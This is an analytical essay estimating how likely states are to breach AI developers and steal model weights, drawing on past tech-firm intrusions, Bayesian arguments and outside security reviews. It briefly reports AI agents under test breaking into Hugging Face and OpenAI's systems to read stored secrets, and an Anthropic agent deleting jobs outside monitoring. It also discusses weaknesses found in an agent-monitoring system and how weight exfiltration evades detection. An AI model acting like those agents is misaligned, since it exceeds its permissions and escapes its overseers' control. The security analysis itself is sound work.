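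Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks between 2010 and 2015, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. The ratio of nearly 70 to one overstates how many attacks public companies kept secret, because Verizon's figure includes companies with no public shareholders to inform. High-technology firms were also more likely to disclose attacks than other firms, which suggests a smaller correction for undisclosed attacks at Apple or Microsoft. But most of these attacks did not involve governments, and state intrusions are probably harder to notice. The one-in-three estimate is a guess, though not an extreme one.

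The count of four intrusions is also debatable. Microsoft believes that the group behind the stolen key was inside its network in 2021, two years before it read customers' mail. Counting those as two intrusions raises the total to five and the chance of at least one at an AI developer to 52 per cent. One could instead leave out the SolarWinds case because the attackers targeted many companies at once, which lowers the total to three and the chance to 35 per cent.

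Even if everyone agreed on a count of four, that is too few to estimate the yearly rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 11.6 per cent. For the four developers over three years, that implies a chance of at least one intrusion between about one in seven and three in four.

Recent years also look safer than they were because of the reporting lag that BusinessThink described. Leaving out 2024 and 2025 raises the estimate only from 44 to 48 per cent.

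### Independence and equal exposure

Multiplying 95.3 per cent by itself 12 times treats the 12 developer-years as independent, but intrusions are often connected. The 2009 and SolarWinds campaigns each hit many companies at once. AI developers share much of their software and many of their suppliers, so one flaw could expose several of them in the same month.

Some groups also attack more than once. The SolarWinds group later targeted the executives' mail, and the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that researchers have tracked the group behind the stolen Microsoft key for over 20 years. If the group with the key also attacked Google in 2009, two groups account for all four cases, and an outsider learns less from them than from attacks by four unrelated groups.

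The assumption that all five firms are equally exposed is even weaker. Microsoft had three intrusions in 17 years, or 17.6 per cent a year. Google had one, or 5.9 per cent, and the count includes none at Amazon, Apple or Meta. The Board's criticism of Microsoft's security suggests the gap is not just luck. The five-firm average of 4.7 per cent does not describe any of the firms well.

If each of the four AI developers has the intrusion rate of one of the five firms, picked separately at random, the chance of at least one intrusion in three years is 40 per cent, close to the original 44. If all four resemble the same firm, because they hire from the same places and copy one another's practices, the chance falls to 28 per cent. There is then a one in five chance that they are all like Microsoft, in which case an intrusion is very likely, and a three in five chance that they are all like the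 firms with no known cases. Those firms' true rate is surely above zero, so the 40 and 28 per cent figures are both somewhat too low.

AI developers also differ from one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A single rate for the four probably overstates the risk at the most careful developer and understates it at the least careful.

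### Choosing a different group

The estimate moves a great deal when the group changes.

| Comparison group | Known intrusions | Firm-years | Rate per year | At least one intrusion at four developers in three years | The same, if one in three becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five firms, 2009–2025 | 4 | 85 | 4.7% | 44% | 84% |
| All but Microsoft, 2009–2025 | 1 | 68 | 1.5% | 16% | 42% |
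| Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing | 4 | 51 | 7.8% | 62% | 96% |
| All five firms, 2020–2025 | 3 | 30 | 10% | 72% | 99% |

An outsider who thinks Microsoft was unusually careless will prefer the second row, and one who thinks states have stepped up their attacks will prefer the last. But known attacks may also have increased because companies have become better at noticing intrusions or more willing to disclose them. The four-day disclosure rule for listed companies is recent, so the share of cases that become public has probably changed since 2009.

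Google is itself a frontier developer, so its record is direct evidence about an AI developer, though it is a single case from before the company had anything like Gemini. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and was already doing so when intruders read its executives' mail in 2023. Microsoft said at the time that it had no evidence they had reached its AI systems.

### Where AI developers may be safer

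The best reason to expect a lower rate of theft at AI developers is that their most valuable asset is one very large file, the model weights. They can concentrate on protecting it, while Microsoft has to protect source code, signing keys and the mail of millions of customers. Anthropic, at least, says it does this. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, its security chief, Jason Clinton, said that the weights were where "we're putting the most amount of security resources".

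A developer can also limit and monitor the data leaving the computers that hold the weights, which is much harder to do for a company's ordinary correspondence. According to Dean, someone stealing weights has to move about 2 terabytes in a month, while someone stealing the month's most useful research ideas needs to move only about a kilobyte. He calls this a difference of around a million times, but the ratio of his figures is about two billion.

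AI developers' having fewer staff is a better reason to lower the 4.7 per cent figure for entry than the size of the weights is. A company with a few thousand staff has fewer old accounts and servers to lose track of than Microsoft does. The size of the weights helps defenders only after an intruder gets in, and does not make it harder to phish an employee or find a forgotten account.

### Where they may be more exposed

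Young companies often put off security work while they grow. Dean wrote in April 2025 that leading American developers had operated with start-up security until recently. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily research. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for protecting weights and thought Google might be at SL3. EconoTimes relayed a more recent press estimate that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which suggests that both have improved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported that their protection against state-backed attackers was still insufficient.

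Growth also means a developer has to protect its model weights in more places, because each data centre that runs a model needs a copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A developer expanding this quickly has to secure many new sites at once, some of which belong to other companies.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Amazon and Google, which host Claude, could extract its weights. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's own set of safety rules, which require stronger protections when a model reaches set levels of capability. The version quoted in the post covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, so it was not meant to stop a government that targeted Anthropic specifically. It also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders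 working for a state.

Using outside hosts raises a developer's risk. The Cyber Safety Review Board warns that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly be in a position to compromise the data of the provider's customers. If a developer and its two hosts each have a 4.7 per cent chance of a state intrusion in a year, the chance of at least one intrusion among the three is about 13 per cent. Many of those intrusions would not harm the developer, since an attacker who can read a cloud provider's office email would still need much more access to reach a customer's model weights. Contractors are another way in, as the workers who reached Claude Mythos Preview showed.

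AI developers probably attract more state interest than the average large technology firm did over the past 17 years, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, thinks Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in this view, but if he is right, the five firms were already heavily targeted and their record is a reasonable guide to breaches at AI developers.

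Doubling the rate raises the chance of at least one intrusion at the four developers from 44 to 69 per cent, and halving it lowers the chance to 25 per cent. The case for raising the rate seems stronger, because the main argument for lowering it, about size and outgoing data, applies mostly to theft of the weights.

### From the office network to the weights

All of these figures are for entry into a company's systems. An intruder who gets in may read some email and leave, copy code or documents, or copy the model weights, and each outcome needs its own estimate.

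In three of the four cases, the attackers accessed the company's own intellectual property or source code, but they are not known to have copied anything as large as a set of weights in any of the four. If half of all such intrusions led to a theft that large, four in a row without one would happen only 6 per cent of the time, so half is a reasonable upper limit on the rate. That limit is uncertain because the attackers may not have wanted anything so large.

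*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers another way to estimate the share. It gives a probability for each stage of an attack in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. An intruder who is already running software on one machine has to gain higher privileges (70 per cent), find the data (85 per cent), move to other machines (65 per cent), gather the data (90 per cent), keep control of the machines (90 per cent) and send the data out (85 per cent). Multiplying these gives a 27 per cent chance of completing all six stages, with a range of 4 to 58 per cent if every stage is set to its low or high estimate.

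These numbers come from a different kind of crime, and 27 per cent may be too high for the theft of a leading model's weights. The weights are much larger than an ordinary company's files, and an AI developer could limit what leaves its network more strictly than most companies do. But a state's hackers are more skilled than most criminals. A team that gets through one stage is also more likely to get through the next, so multiplying the success rates of the stages understates its chances.

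The table applies the original rate of 4.7 per cent to each outcome. The shares for weights are assumptions.

| Outcome at one or more of four developers in three years | Share of intrusions | Public cases only | If one in three becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into internal systems | All | 44% | 84% |
| Access to code or internal documents | Three in four | 35% | 74% |
| Theft of weights, weak inner defences | 50% | 25% | 58% |
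| Theft of weights, moderate inner defences | 25% | 13% | 35% |
| Theft of weights, strong inner defences | 5% | 3% | 8% |

The estimate for weight theft ranges from 3 to 58 per cent, mostly because past cases barely constrain the share of intrusions that reach the weights. It is therefore much safer to conclude that AI developers will probably suffer a state intrusion than that a state will probably steal a model. Security professionals may know things that the count leaves out, though. Dean reports a strong consensus, in anonymous polls at AI security workshops, that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and in his own scenario China does so in early 2027. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft so far should lower these estimates, and should lower them more if a theft would be likely to become public.

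### Famous cases and quiet years

One objection is that this exercise relies on famous break-ins, such as the attack on Google and the theft of the Microsoft key, so the resulting rate may reflect fame more than risk. The same problem affects arguments that go straight from a single example to AI developers. The F-35 talk does this, and in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who works on the subject at RAND, discusses what sophisticated real-world breaches can teach. Such examples are good evidence of what a capable state can do, but they can't show how often it happens, because a list of famous break-ins includes only organisations that were broken into.

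The best way to avoid overestimating the breach rate is to choose firms by a rule unrelated to break-ins and to include the years without a known intrusion. The five firms in the example were chosen for their size, so Apple's 17 years count as much as Microsoft's, even though years without an intrusion get no press coverage. The example excludes SolarWinds and F5 because hardly anyone would have listed them among leading technology firms if they had not been hacked.

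The example does not fully follow its own rule. It starts in 2009, the year of the attack on Google, and starting with a famous case inflates the rate. If the period began in 2010, there would be three intrusions in 80 firm-years, and the 44 per cent would fall to 37 per cent. Choosing firms that are large today lowers the rate. The 2009 attackers also hit Yahoo and Adobe, and a list of leading technology firms drawn up that year might well have included both.

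The rule does not correct for intrusions that never became public. *A tale of two cybers* found a bias towards well-known victims, so the record for Google is probably more complete than the record for a small supplier. But if Oppenheimer is right, the missing cases are also the ones most like a theft of weights. Leaving out obscure intrusions makes the rate too low, whereas the critic fears it is too high.

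## Whether the lack of any known weight theft shows resistance

Past intrusions at other technology firms suggest that a state will probably get into at least one leading AI developer within a few years, and may already have done so. Nobody has publicly shown that a government took a leading model's weights, but this is weak evidence of good security. A thief can copy weights without removing the originals, so the developer may not notice.

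### What has leaked and how it came out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. This still seems to be true of the leading developers a year later. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news article from 6 December, treats the theft of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as a danger and reports no actual case. But the safety report's wording doesn't rule out a theft that nobody noticed or that the victim kept secret.

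Anthropic's statements are narrower, because they concern the one incident in which contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, when it had just begun to investigate, it said only that there was no indication of activity beyond the vendor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August, it stated that the contractors had not taken weights.

Several developers have lost control of weights. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and the weights of its new image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on a forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mistral's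 chief executive confirmed within days that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

NovelAI's loss was theft by any ordinary definition, so the safety report's claim is accurate only for larger developers. The other two cases were leaks by people who had been given the weights or who worked for someone who had.

The public learned of all three losses because people who wanted others to have the models posted copies. Criminals who want money also tend to reveal what they have taken. In September 2026 someone offered Mistral's code for sale, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that it closely resembled code leaked in May. In October, criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". *AI company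 Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that Fireworks informed the affected customers and that one of them, the software company Notion, published its own notice. Fireworks has not said that the criminals took any weights.

A spy has no reason to post or sell what he takes. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and the United States, passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 until 1949. In 1948, an outsider would have found no public sign that anyone had stolen the bomb's design from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had decrypted Soviet messages that pointed to him. His spying lasted about eight years, twice as long as ChatGPT had been available in November 2026, so a spy could have stolen model weights by then without the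 public knowing.

### The probability of silence

The public learns of a weight theft only if someone seriously attacks the developer (probability *a*), the attack succeeds (*s*), the developer detects the theft (*d*) and the news gets out (*p*). Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened. The probability of a publicly known theft is therefore *a* × *s* × *d* × *p*, and the probability of no known theft is 1 − (*a* × *s* × *d* × *p*).

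Suppose a developer with weak defences has a 50 per cent chance of facing a serious attack, and the attack has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. Suppose also that the developer notices 40 per cent of thefts and the public learns of 40 per cent of those. The chance of a publicly known theft is then 6.4 per cent, so even a weak developer has a 93.6 per cent chance of a clean public record. A developer whose defences always hold is certain to have one. The likelihood ratio in favour of strong defences is therefore 1 divided by 0.936, or about 1.07. If an outsider starts with a 30 per cent probability that the developer can resist a state, the lack of any known theft raises it to about 31 per cent.

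The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions. The chance that an attack on a weak developer succeeds is 0.8 throughout.

| Assumption about a weak developer | *a* | *d* | *p* | Chance of silence | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 94% | 1.07 | 31% |
| A serious attack is very likely | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 88% | 1.13 | 33% |
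| Every theft becomes public | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 1.67 | 42% |
| Attack very likely, most thefts become public | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 42% | 2.40 | 51% |

Even if every theft became public, the lack of any known theft could not raise the estimate above 42 per cent if the chance of a serious attack stayed at one half. This is because a weak developer that nobody attacks would have no known thefts either.

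These figures probably overstate how much can be inferred from silence, because they are based on a weak developer noticing 40 per cent of thefts. A developer that is bad at keeping intruders out is probably also bad at noticing them. Suppose the weak developer notices only 10 per cent of thefts, while a strong one loses its weights in 10 per cent of serious attacks and notices 90 per cent of those losses. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of silence is 98.4 per cent for the weak developer and 98.2 per cent for the strong one, so silence is almost no evidence of which kind a developer is.

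The lack of any known theft becomes stronger evidence of resistance as it extends over more years and companies. If the starting figures applied to each of four weak developers in each of three years, the chance that no theft became public in those 12 developer-years would be 45 per cent. Compared with four developers that never lose anything, the likelihood ratio is 2.2, which raises an outsider's estimate that the developers are resistant from 30 to 49 per cent.

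That calculation treats each year as an independent test, but a developer that could not see a theft in 2024 may well be unable to see one in 2026. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the four could notice a theft, and an even chance that each would notice 80 per cent of thefts. The average detection rate is still 40 per cent, but the ratio falls to 1.7 and the final estimate is 42 per cent.

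### The probability that a theft has happened

A developer too weak to resist a state may still have avoided theft through luck. To judge whether a state has already stolen the developer's weights, an outsider starts with a prior probability of theft and estimates how likely a theft would be to have become public by now.

At the starting figures, developers notice 40 per cent of thefts and the public learns of 40 per cent of those, or 16 per cent of all thefts. Suppose the prior probability of a theft is 30 per cent. Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 300 contain a theft, and in 252 of those the public has not heard of it. The public has also heard of no theft in the 700 worlds without one. If no theft is known, the probability that one has happened is therefore 252 out of 952, or 26 per cent. If developers noticed 90 per cent of thefts and the public learned of 90 per cent of those, the public would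 know of 81 per cent. Only 57 worlds would then contain an unknown theft, and the probability would fall to 57 out of 757, or 7.5 per cent.

The lack of any known theft multiplies the odds that one has happened by the share of thefts that stay hidden. It would halve those odds if half of all thefts became public, and cut them to a tenth if 90 per cent did, as would happen if detection and disclosure each worked about 95 per cent of the time.

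When most thefts stay hidden, the lack of any known theft should change the estimated probability of theft only slightly. The estimates of weight theft derived from past break-ins at large technology firms ran from 3 to 58 per cent. If 16 per cent of thefts become public, the lack of a known theft should lower the 58 per cent estimate to 54 and the 3 per cent estimate to 2.5, which leaves most of the disagreement in place.

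### When silence would be informative

The lack of any known weight theft would be strong evidence of resistance if serious attacks were nearly certain, developers noticed almost every theft, and the news always got out. The evidence on these conditions is uneven.

States are clearly interested. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs, and Constantin lists other cases that have alarmed Silicon Valley, including a Russian charged with stalking staff at the data-analysis company Palantir. But trying to place or pressure an employee is not the same as trying to copy the weights. RAND estimates that the top nations can run more than 100 standard operations a year, which suggests that they easily have the capacity to target each leading developer's weights. But distillation already gives Chinese companies part of what they would gain from a theft, which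 may make an attempt less attractive. A value of *a* between 0.5 and 0.9 seems reasonable, though nobody outside the intelligence services can check it.

Detection is probably the weakest condition. The size of the weights helps defenders. The work of a computer running a model is also "largely predictable", as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out, so unusual activity should stand out. But detecting a patient thief is still a research problem. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), such a thief can hide within a model's normal variation unless the defender combines evidence from many responses. Warr works at Anthropic, so at least one developer is working on this problem, but a published method does not show that any developer runs it on all its servers.

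A developer can also have evidence of an attack and fail to act on it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks after OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as the passwords and keys that programs use. A foreign intelligence service that takes care to hide should be harder to catch than OpenAI's own agents on computers it was supposed to be watching. OpenAI did eventually work out in some detail what its agents had done, which counts in its favour.

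The four-day disclosure rule for listed companies has covered Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026, and it already covered Alphabet. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model was not important to investors. If the rule raised *p* from 0.4 to 0.8, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.07 to 1.15. The gain is small because *d* stays at 0.4. The Justice Department can also delay publication, as it did for F5.

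Anthropic's voluntary reports also help, but readers have to trust that they are complete. Even thezvi, who welcomed the August 2026 report, did so only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A government's theft of weights is an obvious example of what such a report might omit.

### Whether staff would talk

People who doubt that a theft could stay secret often point out that AI companies leak. Journalists regularly obtain internal memos and accounts of private meetings. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, notes that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times how outside reviews had rated the companies' defences. People willing to tell a journalist about a security rating might also mention a theft.

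How long a secret lasts depends mostly on how many people know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance per year of telling a reporter. If 500 people know, the secret will almost certainly come out within a year. If ten know, it has a 55 per cent chance of lasting three years. OpenAI's whole staff knew about the 2023 forum intrusion for more than a year before the press did. A company whose weights had been stolen would probably tell far fewer people, especially if the FBI asked it to keep quiet.

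The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview came out quickly because someone involved wanted to show it off. SiliconANGLE reports that screenshots and a live demonstration backed Bloomberg's account. The group had found the model by combining a contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had chosen, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Far fewer people can copy the weights, and an intelligence officer who stole them would not reveal the theft to a reporter.

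Staff leaks are therefore a good reason to raise *p* but not *d*. If leaks raised *p* to 0.9 while *d* stayed at 0.4, the public would learn of 36 per cent of thefts. Starting from 30 per cent, the probability of a hidden theft would fall to 22 per cent instead of 26.

### What Western intelligence would see

American and allied agencies spy on the governments that would steal the weights, so they might discover a theft that the developer missed. They may also be better placed to recognise one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

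The United States has also been willing to accuse Chinese companies publicly, as NSA, CISA and FBI did in their advisory on distillation. If the government knew of a stolen copy of Claude or GPT, it would have an even stronger accusation to make, and some officials would surely want to make it. This is the best argument that the lack of such an accusation is evidence against theft, and it deserves some weight.

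But the advisory dates the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the agencies published it nearly two years after the earliest activity it describes. Publishing also carried relatively little risk for them, because the traffic had passed through American companies' own systems and Anthropic had already made similar accusations in February. An agency that published evidence of a weight theft could lose a source inside a foreign intelligence service.

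Two atomic spies identified from the same decrypted messages were publicly exposed more than forty years apart. Fuchs was in the newspapers within weeks of confessing. The second, Theodore Hall, was also a physicist at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and using the messages in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them. The public learned about him in the mid-1990s, after the US government released the messages.

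Suppose that intelligence agencies discover 30 per cent of the thefts that would otherwise stay hidden, and that half of those discoveries reach the public. The share of thefts that become public would then rise from 16 to 29 per cent, and the probability of a hidden theft would fall from 26 to 23 per cent. The agencies would lower that probability much more only if they were both very good at finding thefts and quick to publish.

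### Whether stolen models would show up in products

A third reply is that a thief has to use the weights for something, so a stolen model should eventually appear in a rival's product. Mistral's model was recognized from its answers, which people who downloaded "miqu" noticed within days were very similar to those of Mistral's own service. Once a suspected copy's weights are available, the original developer can compare them directly with its own, which makes copying hard to deny.

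A government does not have to release anything, though, if its intelligence service wants the model only for its own use. A company that received the weights from its government could offer the model as an online service without letting anyone download it. It could also privately use the stolen model to train a new one, which would have different weights.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which is some reassurance. DeepSeek and Alibaba would take a large risk by releasing a lightly altered copy of Claude, because Anthropic could check. The published models are therefore unlikely to be copies, but this is no evidence about models that a company or government keeps private.

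Distillation makes the remaining evidence much harder to interpret. A rival model that resembles Claude in its style and mistakes could have been trained on Claude's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory states that distillation gives Chinese companies much shorter development times and lower costs, which one would also expect to see at a company working with stolen weights.

Distillation can make a rival model's resemblance to an American one much weaker evidence of theft. Suppose 2 per cent of rival models use stolen weights, 60 per cent are distilled and the rest are independent, and that a close resemblance appears in 90 per cent of the stolen group, 70 per cent of the distilled and 5 per cent of the independent. A close resemblance then raises the probability of theft from 2 per cent to only 4. If nobody distilled, so that 98 per cent of rival models were independent, the same resemblance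 would raise it to 27 per cent. A suspicious product would therefore have been more useful evidence of theft before distillation became common, which is now the more likely explanation in most cases.

A sudden jump in the quality of a company's models is also weak evidence of theft. The safety report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best openly published ones, so a company can get close to the leaders by using open models.

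### How long a theft takes to surface

All three replies are more convincing for older thefts, because a secret that survives one year may not survive five. The table shows the situation in December 2026 if each theft has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public in each year after it happens. It uses a 30 per cent prior for a theft at each date.

| Date of the theft | Chance it would be public by now | 30% becomes |
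|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 49% | 18% |
| December 2024 | 36% | 22% |
| December 2025 | 20% | 26% |
| June 2026 | 11% | 28% |

The lack of any known theft is fairly good evidence about the models of 2023, but hardly anyone still needs those protected. It is weakest as evidence about the newest models, which a government would most want to know about. If an outsider waits until the record on today's models is informative, the developers will already have replaced the defences being judged.

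The 20 per cent rate is a guess, and it could be too low for AI developers, which get far more press attention than most companies. At 50 per cent a year, a theft in December 2023 would have an 88 per cent chance of being public by now, but one in June 2026 would have only a 29 per cent chance. So even at the higher rate, a recent theft would probably still be hidden.

### Three explanations of the clean record

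There may be no known theft of a developer's weights because the developer resisted a serious attack, because nobody seriously tried, or because someone stole them without the public finding out. In the last case, the developer may not have noticed the theft, or may have noticed it and kept quiet.

The table gives the probability of each of these explanations under three sets of assumptions, after taking into account that no theft is known. In each set, the outsider starts with a 30 per cent probability that the developer's defences always hold and a 70 per cent probability that a serious attack would succeed four times in five.

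| Explanation | Starting figures | Serious attack very likely (*a* = 0.9) | Thefts usually found and published (*d* and *p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody seriously tried | 52% | 11% | 65% |
| The developer resisted | 23% | 43% | 28% |
| Stolen, and the developer has not noticed | 18% | 33% | 4% |
| Stolen, noticed and kept quiet | 7% | 13% | 3% |

At the starting figures, half of the imagined developers never faced a serious attack, so the lack of an attack is a more likely explanation than resistance. Resistance becomes the most likely explanation when attacks are very likely, but theft then has a combined probability of 46 per cent. An outsider who is sure that states have attacked should therefore be both more impressed by the defences and more worried about hidden theft. When thefts usually become public, hidden theft is very unlikely, but the most likely explanation is that nobody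 tried. The common view that a clean record proves good security depends on both attacks being likely and thefts usually becoming public.

Evidence other than the lack of known theft can help distinguish between the explanations. A developer that had resisted serious attacks should have records of intruders it caught after they got past the outer defences. Publishing one such case would be good publicity, yet no developer is publicly known to have stopped a state attacker close to its weights. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer that had stopped a serious state attack would have published an account of it. Using the starting figures, the lack of such an account then lowers the probability of resistance from 23 to 19 per cent. The drop is small because the chance of publication is low, as a developer may not want attackers to know what caught them.

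The agencies that track attackers are the ones to ask whether anyone has seriously tried to steal weights. If they published the number of serious operations they had seen against AI developers, without names or methods, outsiders could replace the guess for *a* with a better estimate. A count of thirty would rule out the idea that states have not tried, though a count of zero would not prove that there had been no attempts.

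A developer could pay skilled testers to try to copy out a dummy file as large as its weights, and publish how often its staff noticed. If they noticed 19 of 20 attempts, *d* would be about 0.95, and the probability of an unnoticed theft would fall from 18 to about 2 per cent. At the same *p* of 0.4, however, the probability of a theft that the developer knew about and kept quiet would rise from 7 to 18 per cent, because it would now notice most of the thefts it had previously missed and would choose not to announce most of those.

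## Outside security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

Outsiders can judge a developer's security without waiting for an attack by checking its defences against a list of what a well-protected company should have. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that reviews of this kind had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's third security level, which is enough to stop criminals but not a capable government. Anthropic objected that the reviewers had not seen its internal systems, but in August it had written that its protections did not cover the most capable state attackers.

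### The Financial Times report

The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The public has a secondhand account of the reviewers' conclusion but not their reasoning.

Small differences in wording matter on such a coarse scale. ynet and The Jerusalem Post give the rating as at or just below level 3. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below", which could include a company at level 1.

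Brianna Rosen once worked at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security. Mehta reports that she told the newspaper the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Those steps could slow the companies' research. She also thought the companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments.

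Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies' spending on security did not match the risks they describe. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Both women favour a larger role for government, so they are not neutral about policy, but neither has an obvious commercial reason to rate the companies harshly.

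According to Faisal, Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. He reports no similar objection from OpenAI.

On the same day, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of entering sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. If the suspicion is correct, AI developers are not the only organizations that cannot keep out a state.

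### What reviewers can learn from outside

A reviewer with no internal access can read a developer's policies, filings and job advertisements, study its known incidents, and interview people who have worked there. Because Claude and ChatGPT answer customers over the internet, the reviewer can also infer that some computers holding their weights must accept requests from outside and cannot be completely isolated. The reviewer can then compare this evidence with the measures RAND recommends for each security level.

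This approach counts a missing control against a developer even if no attacker has exploited it. It therefore avoids the main weakness of inferring security from attacks, which become evidence only if they are attempted, detected and reported.

But the reviewer has to guess how well the controls work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and a rule that computers run only approved software. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. If every combination of six is equally likely, the chance that both the data limits and the two-person rule have no redacted caveats is 13 per cent. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether the caveats are minor.

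Plans are also easy to mistake for working controls. In October 2024 Anthropic described measures it intended to take, including fake model weights to expose intruders and regular sweeps of its premises for listening devices, but it called these descriptions non-binding. A reviewer with access could ask whether the fake weights are in place and whether anyone has ever accessed them.

Reviewers of other parts of Anthropic's work have had that kind of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI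 agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Reading the public description would probably not have revealed these weaknesses.

Even reviewers with internal access may miss a gap that the company itself doesn't know about. In one incident described in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Automatic monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the agents that the first agent started. Anthropic found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. If a reviewer had asked a month earlier whether Anthropic monitored agents there, the company might have given an honest but wrong answer.

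### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In the August report, Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (several used one after another) as "out of scope".

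Faisal and ai.rud.is both report that Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently meet the standard needed against the kind of attackers it left out of scope, and that it was investing heavily to get there. This goes further than leaving those attackers out of scope, which a company can do without knowing that they would succeed.

Anthropic expects the problem to become harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is at different stages of development. Its models, which can also help attackers, are improving faster than its defences. It also thinks its measures against distillation and its stricter checks on customers make theft more attractive.

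The most valuable model may be one the public cannot use. thezvi notes that the August report describes a model, called only Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic intends to use only internally, so outsiders cannot distill it.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders could cover a few spies or hundreds of ordinary staff. Until May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains ASL-3, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic 2023), Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called the revision minor.

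Anthropic put ASL-3 into force in the same month, with the release of Claude Opus 4, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the new exclusion appeared to cover any employee with access to systems that process the weights. On that reading, an employee with such access would count as "sophisticated" regardless of skill, even if they stole as clumsily as Linwei Ding did at Google.

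Staff at Amazon and Google, which host Claude and may be able to extract its weights, are harder to classify. If their engineers count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 doesn't cover them, and Anthropic can meet its standard while the risk remains. If they count as outsiders, a host that decided to copy the weights would commit corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

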